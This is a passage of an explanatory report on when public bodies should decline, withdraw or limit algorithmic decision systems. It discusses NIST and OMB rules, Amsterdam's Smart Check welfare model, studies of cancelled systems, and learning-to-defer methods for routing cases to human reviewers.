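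In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, an earlier one-page outline for a conference session, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) asked what values should guide a refusal and how an engineer could defend one to a superior. They pointed out that engineers who object usually have no say, because someone higher up decides. They also asked whether people who call for a moratorium want to reject a technology for good or only until there are rules for it. The outline contains no answers, but the distinction between permanent and temporary refusal is useful, since a temporary refusal needs conditions for ending it.

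*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined cases from a public incident database and a survey of practitioners, and found that organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to develop them for a wide range of reasons as well as ethical objections.

### The process that the system would replace

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht gives the best reply to this kind of criticism in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. He accepts that predictive systems are biased and make mistakes, but points out that people have the same faults and that human judgment is nearly impossible to fix. He thinks a system should be judged by whether it beats the process already in use, and that it usually does. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

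Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm. An agency that declined the tool on principle would have given up that improvement. But the workers used other information to choose better, rather than directing investigations towards the children with the highest scores. The result therefore supports giving workers the tool, but is poor evidence for automating their decisions.

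The reply is much weaker when the objection is that the system's purpose is illegitimate. If a state should not detain people for predicted crimes, judges' poor predictions do not justify using a machine that predicts well. An official who cannot end the practice still faces a hard choice. A better tool might mean fewer people in jail next month, but it might also make the practice look respectable and delay reform. Narayanan is sympathetic to that worry but admits that it is hard to test.

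For the other grounds, a deployer should compare the expected harm with the system to the expected harm under the existing process. Errors are only one part of that harm. A slow process harms people while they wait, and an overloaded one never reaches some of them. For each class of cases, the sum on each side is:

*expected harm = wrong decisions × harm of each + people waiting × harm of the wait + people never reached × harm of each*

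If a system might fail, the deployer should add the probability of failure multiplied by the harm until a fallback takes over.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A city pays emergency grants and is considering a system that would decide applications the same day. Each year, 9,000 entitled applicants have a fixed address and ordinary papers, and 1,000 have neither. The city measures harm by the number of weeks entitled people go without the money. For simplicity, it ignores wrongful payments and system failures.

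Everyone now waits two weeks for a decision, and some applicants give up before a caseworker opens the file. Staff wrongly refuse 4% of the remaining ordinary applicants and 10% of those without papers. The system would raise those rates to 6% and 30%. A wrongly refused ordinary applicant usually appeals and loses another 10 weeks, while one without an address may never get the letter and loses 40 weeks.

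| Weeks without money | Ordinary: staff | Ordinary: system | No papers: staff | No papers: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | 8,500 × 2 = 17,000 | 0 | 950 × 2 = 1,900 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals | 340 × 10 = 3,400 | 540 × 10 = 5,400 | 95 × 40 = 3,800 | 300 × 40 = 12,000 |
| Giving up | 500 × 20 = 10,000 | 0 | 50 × 40 = 2,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30,400** | **5,400** | **7,700** | **12,000** |

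The city should use the system for ordinary applicants, even though it makes more mistakes than the staff, because waiting does far more harm than the extra mistakes. It should decline to use it for applicants without papers. Using the system only for ordinary applicants would reduce total harm from 38,100 weeks to 13,100 and give staff more time for the difficult cases. Using it for everyone would reduce the total to 17,400 weeks, and the city might choose this if it looked only at the combined totals.

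Real figures are much harder to get. Few offices know how often their staff are wrong, and nobody records people who never apply. A limited pilot, such as Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, can supply some of the numbers. The sum also counts every lost week equally, but the city might reasonably give more weight to weeks lost by people who are already homeless. The city should also compare more than two options, since hiring more caseworkers could shorten the wait without adding any wrong refusals.

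### Making refusal part of the procedure

An organisation is more likely to seriously consider not using a system if someone has to make that decision at a fixed point. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes such a point. Most users of the framework start by mapping the system's purpose, setting, likely benefits and costs, and the people it could affect. They should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it. If they go ahead, they test the system in conditions like those of its intended use, then decide again whether it achieves its purpose and should proceed. The second decision is necessary because the first comes before most of the test results.

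NIST does not set an error rate at which an organisation must decline to use a system, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Its companion guidance, *Manage*, warns that AI may not be the right solution to a problem and suggests considering non-automated methods. It lists the outline by Barocas and colleagues among its references. NIST is now revising the framework. For the mapping stage, a team could also use the questions in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022). These questions come from the social-science study of validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

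US federal agencies have firmer duties under M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing processes and covers the effects of using or not using AI. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. A named person then receives the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk.

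After signing, an official cannot blame the decision on a committee or claim never to have seen the objections. But OMB encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for what the system is meant to achieve, and that person may want it to go ahead. NIST's framework makes executive leaders responsible for these decisions, and they are further from the work but also less attached to one project. Green would go further and require public approval before a government agency could adopt an algorithm.

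Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet OMB's minimum practices or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses as no longer high-impact, which exempted them. Several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had published no update. Reclassification may have been correct in some of these cases, but an agency that classifies its own uses can also avoid deciding whether to stop them.

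Agencies must also schedule reassessments and repeat them after a significant change to a system or its use. A decision to decline should be reviewed in a similar way, or it may stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The city in the example could agree to reconsider if a test showed that the system wrongly refused fewer than 19% of entitled applicants without papers, because the harm would then be lower than under its staff. If the city had declined because it lacked a fallback, it could reverse the decision once it had trained people to take over. If it had declined because the purpose was illegitimate, a more accurate version would give it no reason to reconsider.

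## When have organisations declined or withdrawn a system?

Organisations seldom explain publicly why they dropped an AI system. Amsterdam is an exception. It gave journalists several versions of Smart Check, its model for screening social assistance applications, and ran their tests on real applicants' data.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019. At the time, a caseworker screened each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.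 It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic contributed to a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and set it to flag any application that scored above 0.56.

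The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it told the city to stop. It considered using age as a risk factor discriminatory and objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing applicants' data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. This dealt with the complaint about age, but changing the variables could not make the data processing proportionate.

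In May 2022 the city tested the model on eleven months of past applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

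Whether a model counts as biased can depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures for the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
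| False positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted an investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, no useful model can equalise all four measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It also admitted that deciding which past cases had warranted investigation was partly subjective, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect bias.

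The city tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood.

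The live pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance that one would find a real problem barely changed. Investigations probably increased because the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but nobody had a good explanation for the reversed bias.

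The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human results from the same months to compare it with.

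In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He thought it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The project manager wanted about another 12 months to refine the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

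The Participation Council had asked for the same thing 20 months earlier, so its objections were not enough by themselves. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of going ahead, and then measured the results on live cases. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam also still employed the caseworkers who used to do the screening, and it had built the model itself, so there was no supplier to buy out. The politician who made the decision answered to the city council and had less to lose from cancellation than the project team. He also had reason to be careful, because the Dutch welfare scandal had brought down the national government in 2021.

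It is less clear that stopping made applicants better off. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the model had been in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Bias alone was therefore a weak reason to prefer the caseworkers. If Lighthouse Reports is right, a better reason was that the model led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. The city promised a report on its staff's biases but has postponed it several times.

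### What usually leads to withdrawal

Two research projects have collected cases like this one. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, covers 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. The researchers found them during 2020 by asking experts for examples and searching news and government documents. Thirty-three of the systems were in North America. More than half of the 61 were in policing and justice, and another 12 dealt with welfare and benefit fraud. The researchers studied 12 of the systems in depth, interviewing 23 people.

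They recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision, which came to more than two per system on average:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
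| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Poor performance is the most common factor, but outsiders often had to uncover it. Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, so that count overstates the role of the courts.

Public bodies stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use. They cancelled nine after a pilot and three during development, and banned 18 in advance, though police may have secretly tried some of those. Leaving out the bans, 31 of 43 cancellations, or 72%, came after the system had gone into use. Some of these systems had done a great deal of harm, though others may have done none. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which ran from 2013 to 2015, falsely accused about 40,000 people. Like Australia's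 "robodebt" scheme, it left people to prove that they had not been overpaid. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and used the results in deciding not to adopt it.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) searched three databases of AI incidents, the research literature and the web for systems that an organisation had abandoned or that critics wanted it to abandon. They selected 40 well-documented cases from different fields and stopped adding more when new ones revealed no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16. Including both kinds let the researchers look for differences between them, which they could not have done with abandoned systems alone.

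They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover the system or its harms, gather evidence, and publicise it. The owner and its critics then argue, the owner or a public authority decides whether to stop, and if so, the organisation winds the system down. Most organisations that abandoned a system chose to do so themselves, usually under pressure. Oregon's human services department halted a child-protection screening tool after four years of work on it, two weeks after an Associated Press story. Court cases always took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement.

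Organisations withdrew systems that the public uses directly, such as chatbots, faster than those that officials use on people who may not know the systems exist. That is worrying for welfare and policing, where people also have more at stake and usually can't go elsewhere. Withdrawal did little for people the system had already affected, because most organisations did not review past decisions. Employers did not reread rejected CVs, and agencies did not reopen closed child-welfare cases. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they replaced A-level grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments.

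Neither collection can show how often organisations withdraw AI systems. The researchers chose cases that had attracted a campaign and left a paper trail, so the 24 abandoned systems do not show that organisations abandon 60% of AI systems. Both collections probably omit models that an agency tested and quietly dropped because it disliked the results, as well as harmful systems that nobody noticed. They probably also exaggerate the influence of journalists and campaigners, who create much of the public record that the researchers relied on. Johnson and colleagues suspect that organisations also had reasons they did not publish, such as financial forecasts. Neither project tested whether people were better off after a system was withdrawn, which was the difficult question in Amsterdam.

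### An order to comply or stop

The US government tried to make agencies decide whether to keep using a system without waiting for a scandal. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 gave them 365 days to meet the minimum practices or stop using systems that fell short. According to the policy site Just Security, a Biden administration memorandum had already required agencies, from December 2024, to stop using systems that they could not bring into compliance.

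A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some purposes qualify, including diagnosing patients, assessing risk in policing, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. High-impact uses need testing, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

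There are two other ways to keep a system running without all the safeguards:

- **A waiver.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.
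- **A pilot.** A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Agencies withdrew some uses by the April 2026 deadline. Besides the four at Veterans Affairs, FedScoop found that the State Department had retired one it had been piloting. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every non-compliant use. NASA said it had removed its non-compliant uses, though its inventory showed no completed independent review for the one high-impact use it kept. The Environmental Protection Agency, like the Department of Energy, reclassified a use as not high-impact. Departments including Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document-search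 tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool was not classified as high-impact.

Homeland Security, which had also missed the deadline, published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. ICE had also retired a CV-screening tool that was a few months old, and the Coast Guard had retired a system for spotting people in distress in the water. But ICE moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted the information about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection decided, without giving a reason, that a tool for checking travellers' identities was no longer high-impact, and it also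 deleted the tool's safeguard information.

FedScoop's two reports identify nine high-impact uses that agencies retired or moved back, plus an unknown number at Labor and NASA. Veterans Affairs alone kept 90 running. The rule may have caused some of the nine withdrawals, but the agencies mostly gave no reasons, and a tool that has run for seven years may have stopped being useful. Year-to-year changes in the totals are not much help either, because agencies compile their own inventories and some offices are unsure what to report, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out.

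The rarity of waivers probably doesn't mean that agencies found the safeguards easy to meet. A waiver has to meet a demanding test and be reviewed every year, whereas an agency can reclassify a use with a written explanation and exempt it from every safeguard. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that Health and Human Services put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the high-impact category, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. One of the uses outside the category would have AI make the "first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for health-service scholarships. The department had counted that tool among its riskier uses a year earlier.

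In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged other agencies to reason in the same way about hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM advised them that AI for evaluating applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM holds that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data and reasoning behind it before adopting it. The European Commission's draft guidelines take nearly the opposite position on human reviewers.

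OPM has a point that a summary an official checks against the full application matters less than a score that settles the outcome. But an agency has to find out whether officials really review outputs independently, and automation bias gives it good reason to doubt that they do. OPM's approach lets the agency assume that the review works and then skip the testing and monitoring that might show otherwise.

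### Why withdrawal is hard

Staff can be the hardest thing to recover. When a court ruled against the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials scrambled to devise a new process, which included training people to assess patients. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it was giving harmful advice, but it had fired its hotline staff shortly before the reports. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a fallback while the system is still running.

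Staff cuts can also leave an agency with too few people to oversee the AI it keeps, according to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture cited in Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Such an agency may be unable to provide the human oversight that M-25-21 requires or to do the work without the system. The memorandum requires the agency to stop using the system but does not provide the staff it would need to stop safely.

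Money already spent can be hard to ignore, even though it is not a good reason to continue a project. Amsterdam estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. That was less than a quarter of the savings the city had expected in a single year. Giving up the project was therefore fairly cheap, but members of the team still wanted to keep going. A larger project that a department had promised to ministers or investors would presumably be harder to stop.

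A supplier's contract can also make a system harder to withdraw, and OMB advises agencies to negotiate terms that prevent lock-in. There is little evidence of how often contracts keep a bad system running, because researchers mostly study systems that organisations gave up or critics attacked. Suppliers may also lose little when one customer leaves. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care the algorithm had cut, while interRAI, which had developed it, paid nothing. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a tool for predicting where crime would occur, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other police forces.

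Officials who run a system are also badly placed to judge whether to stop it. The US Small Business Administration was testing a Palantir system to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans and had left it out of its public inventory. Its managers said the system was not high-impact, but the agency's inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The managers' position is hard to defend, since M-25-21 lists fraud detection among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact. The pilot might have been exempt, but only if the chief AI officer had certified it.

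Outside reviewers can find such problems but cannot always make an agency act. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that a Treasury inspector general reviewed five AI uses at the tax service and found that four had no documents showing how staff had tested the data. The tax service promised that by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to comply or stop, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses it had already deployed. The inspector general recommended that the tax service follow OMB's requirements, but under M-25-21 the agency that runs a system decides whether to switch it off.

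## How can the level of human discretion be set case by case?

An organisation that keeps using an AI system still has to decide how much of each case to leave to its staff. It can give staff the same discretion in every case, or vary it with the stakes, the system's confidence and the skill of the available staff.

### From deciding alone to being told afterwards

The approval and veto levels described earlier belong to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale, applying the levels separately to four parts of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying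 it out. A welfare system could therefore collect an applicant's records automatically but leave the decision entirely to a caseworker.

Six arrangements cover most of the practical options, from least to most automated:

| Arrangement | Level on the scale | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 1 | The whole judgment, including which facts matter |
| Judges first, then sees advice | None | An independent view, and the choice of whether to revise it |
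| Sees advice first | 2–4 | A free choice, but with the system's answer already in mind |
| Approves | 5 | The power to hold up an output by withholding consent |
| May veto within a time limit | 6 | The power to stop an output, if the operator acts in time |
| Is told afterwards | 7 | The chance to reverse the decision, if it is reversible |

At levels 8 and 9 the person hears about a decision only on asking, or only if the computer is set to report it.

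The scale does not account for whether caseworkers make their own judgment before or after seeing the system's advice. A caseworker who records a provisional decision before seeing the advice cannot have copied it, and the office learns how often its staff are wrong without help. But every case then needs a full human judgment, so the system saves no labour. Showing the advice first is quicker, though it may influence which documents the caseworker opens.

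The difference between approval and veto matters most when staff are busy. Suppose a system produces 60 decisions an hour and a reviewer needs three minutes to check one. Under an approval rule, the reviewer clears 20 and the queue grows by 40 every hour. Under a veto rule with a short time limit, the other 40 take effect unread. An office that can tolerate delay better than mistakes should require approval, and so should one whose mistakes are hard to undo. (AI agents that ask permission before acting pose the same choice.)

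Another option is for the system to pick out a few facts from a long file and leave the conclusion to the operator, without recommending a decision. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this approach in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. The operator can check each fact against the file and combine it with other information, such as something the applicant said in an interview. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss from poor judgments by more than half, compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because extra information can mislead. However, Guo and Spiess also simulated the decision-makers and assumed that the designer and the operator want the same thing. A designer who instead wanted more refusals could highlight only the facts that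 counted against an applicant.

The scale is a useful list of options, but it gives little help in choosing among them. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that critics faulted it for giving no guidance on system design, which the 1978 report never set out to provide. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale also does not easily describe a person who steers the work at several points. Chiodo and colleagues point out that answering 20 yes-or-no questions along the way is far easier than choosing among the million or so finished options those answers would distinguish.

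### Passing the doubtful cases to a person

Deferral lets an office set the level of human discretion for each case. The system decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person, so one applicant may get a fully human decision and the next a fully automated one.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could leave a smudged letter unclassified, which became known as the reject option. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the standard version of the rule. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and a fixed amount *c* for passing a case on, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*.

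When a public office passes a case to a human reviewer, it uses the reviewer's time and risks the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units, a review takes time worth 5 units, and reviewers err in 4% of cases. The expected loss from a review is then 5 + (0.04 × 100) = 9 units. If the system has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected loss from letting it decide is 100*p*. The office should therefore send the case to a person when the system's chance of error exceeds 9%.

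In general, a case should go to a person when:

*system's chance of error > reviewers' chance of error + (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong decision)*

The threshold therefore falls as the stakes rise, but it never drops below the reviewers' own error rate:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if reviewers err in 4% of cases | Threshold if reviewers err in 12% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 37% |
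| 100 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 12.5% |

The reviewers' error rate must be measured on the kind of cases they will receive. An office might measure 4% across all its past cases and then build a system that refers only the hard ones, where its reviewers err 12% of the time. Each review then costs 5 + 12 = 17 units, so the threshold should be 17%. If the office kept the 9% threshold, it would refer cases in which the system had a 13% chance of error. Each referral would raise the expected cost from 13 units to 17 and use up a reviewer's time.

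The rule also depends on the system's error estimates being accurate. For example, a system might report a 5% chance of error for each of 1,000 applications from people with no fixed address but be wrong about 30% of them, perhaps because its training data included very few such people. Since 5% is below both thresholds, it would decide them all itself, at an expected cost of 30,000 units. Sending them all to reviewers would cost 17,000, even if the reviewers erred 12% of the time. The mistake is also hard to discover because no reviewer sees these cases.

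A deployer can protect itself by having people decide whole classes of cases, regardless of the system's reported confidence. It should define those classes by facts it can check without the system, such as whether the applicant has no fixed address, the case falls under a rule that changed last month, or the application is for a kind of help that the training data barely covered. The emergency-grants office in the earlier example did this when it kept applicants without papers out of the automated process. An office may also reserve cases because the people affected are owed a human judgment.

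The deployer can test the confidence figures by having people review a random sample of the cases that the system would have handled itself, much as DWP mixes a random control group into its flagged requests. Reviewing 50 of the 1,000 applications would cost 250 units. The office would expect to find two or three errors if the system's 5% error rate were right, and about 15 if the true rate were 30%. It is important to check each class separately, because a system can be right about its average error rate and badly wrong about a small group.

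If more cases pass the threshold than staff can review, sending the ones where the system is most likely to be wrong may waste reviewers' time. Suppose the system has a 40% chance of error on one case and reviewers have a 35% chance. On another, the system has a 25% chance of error and reviewers have a 5% chance. With the costs above, reviewing the first case saves nothing after the cost of the review, while reviewing the second saves 15 units. The office should send the second case, even though the system is less likely to be wrong on it. Choosing well requires estimates of both the system's and the reviewers' chances of error on each case.

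### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) called this approach learning to defer. Its example is a program that looks for melanoma but is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind, and so has low confidence in those cases. Under the reject option, it would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. It should also pass on more of the cases that the doctor knows well, even some about which it is fairly confident.

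In training, the system tries to minimise the loss of the whole process:

*total loss = model's loss on the cases it keeps + human's loss on the cases it passes on*

Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is a special case of this formula, in which the human's expected loss is always the same. Real reviewers, however, are better at some cases than others. They may also be biased against a group, and a less biased model should then keep more of that group's cases. The researchers tested the method with three simulated decision-makers: one who was accurate but ignored fairness, one who was strongly biased and one who was inconsistent. Deferral made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. The data were partly synthetic because real decisions were difficult to obtain and evaluate.

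Mozannar and Sontag argued that this method did not really let the model adapt to the human. They also criticised the simpler approach of training the model by itself, estimating how often the expert is right, and letting whichever is more confident decide. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. Trained alone, the model fits one line to both groups and classifies neither well. If it is trained to work with the expert, it can fit the smaller group and pass the larger one to the expert.

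Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the model for the correct answer, and also for deferring whenever the expert got that example right. They proved that, for a sufficiently flexible model, minimising this training loss leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The expert may do better partly because they have information the model lacks. The training data don't have to include that information, only the expert's decisions.

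A model that has learned to leave the larger group of cases to an expert may handle those cases poorly, so an organisation can't simply use it as a fallback when the expert is ill. The method also determines which cases people see. An operator who receives only deferred cases can't override the others unless the deployer provides a way to call them in, as Amsterdam did for its income staff.

People also get tired, but the early methods treated an expert's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Between early and late morning, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% to 71.7%. The paper's system estimates an expert's accuracy from the time and their results on recent cases, and passes them fewer cases when it predicts lower accuracy.

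They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. Average AUC was 0.837, compared with 0.792 for ordinary learning to defer. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. They also replayed the recorded answers of three people who had labelled ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

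The system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it defers to the expert. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it should occasionally defer just to check. They also warn that managers could use the records to monitor individual workers, that the system reduces human oversight whenever it rates the expert as unreliable, and that nobody has yet validated it with real clinicians.

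*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that each case sent to a person leaves them a little more tired for the next. The system therefore has to plan a whole session and save the person's attention for the cases that need it most. The deployer sets an upper and a lower limit on the share of cases that people handle. The upper limit prevents overload, and the lower limit could help staff stay in practice, which matters if they are the fallback. This work also used simulated people, whose accuracy depended on how many cases they had handled and not on how difficult those cases were.

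Other recent work deals with changes in which experts are available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning while experts come and go and their accuracy changes. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) avoids training the system on particular experts, which would suit an office with high staff turnover. It also describes an earlier method, DeCCaF, that accounts for limited staff and for some errors being worse than others. A benefits office would need both, since wrongly refusing someone money for food is usually worse than wrongly paying a small advance.

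### Limits on discretion itself

Once a case reaches a person, the organisation can still restrict what that person may do. Limits make sense if staff often override a good system for bad reasons. The next section covers the evidence on how accurate overrides are. The usual limits are requiring a written reason, requiring a second signature, allowing overrides in only one direction, and capping their number.

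A written reason gives the person affected something to dispute, and a manager can read a month of reasons to look for a pattern. But if only overrides need one, agreeing with the system becomes easier than overriding it. A caseworker with 30 files left may accept a doubtful score to avoid ten minutes of typing. The office can reduce this pressure by keeping the form short and also asking caseworkers to explain a random sample of acceptances.

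Requiring a second signature blocks more unjustified overrides, but also more justified ones. Suppose two colleagues judge independently, and each would approve 10% of unjustified overrides and 80% of justified ones. Together they would let through 1% of the unjustified overrides but block 36% of the justified ones. In practice, the second person often sees the first signature and may trust it, so the rule probably blocks fewer overrides of both kinds. It suits decisions where a wrong override would be disastrous and the system's own answer is fairly safe.

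One-way overrides let staff depart from the system only to be more lenient, or only to be more cautious. DWP's arrangement works roughly like this, since its staff can clear a flagged request but cannot flag one. This protects claimants from a suspicious or prejudiced official, but it doesn't help catch frauds the model misses. Leniency can also be unfair. If staff make exceptions mostly for people who remind them of themselves, everyone else is worse off by comparison, even though nobody is treated more harshly than the system recommended. When help is scarce, giving it to one applicant as an exception also means that another goes without.

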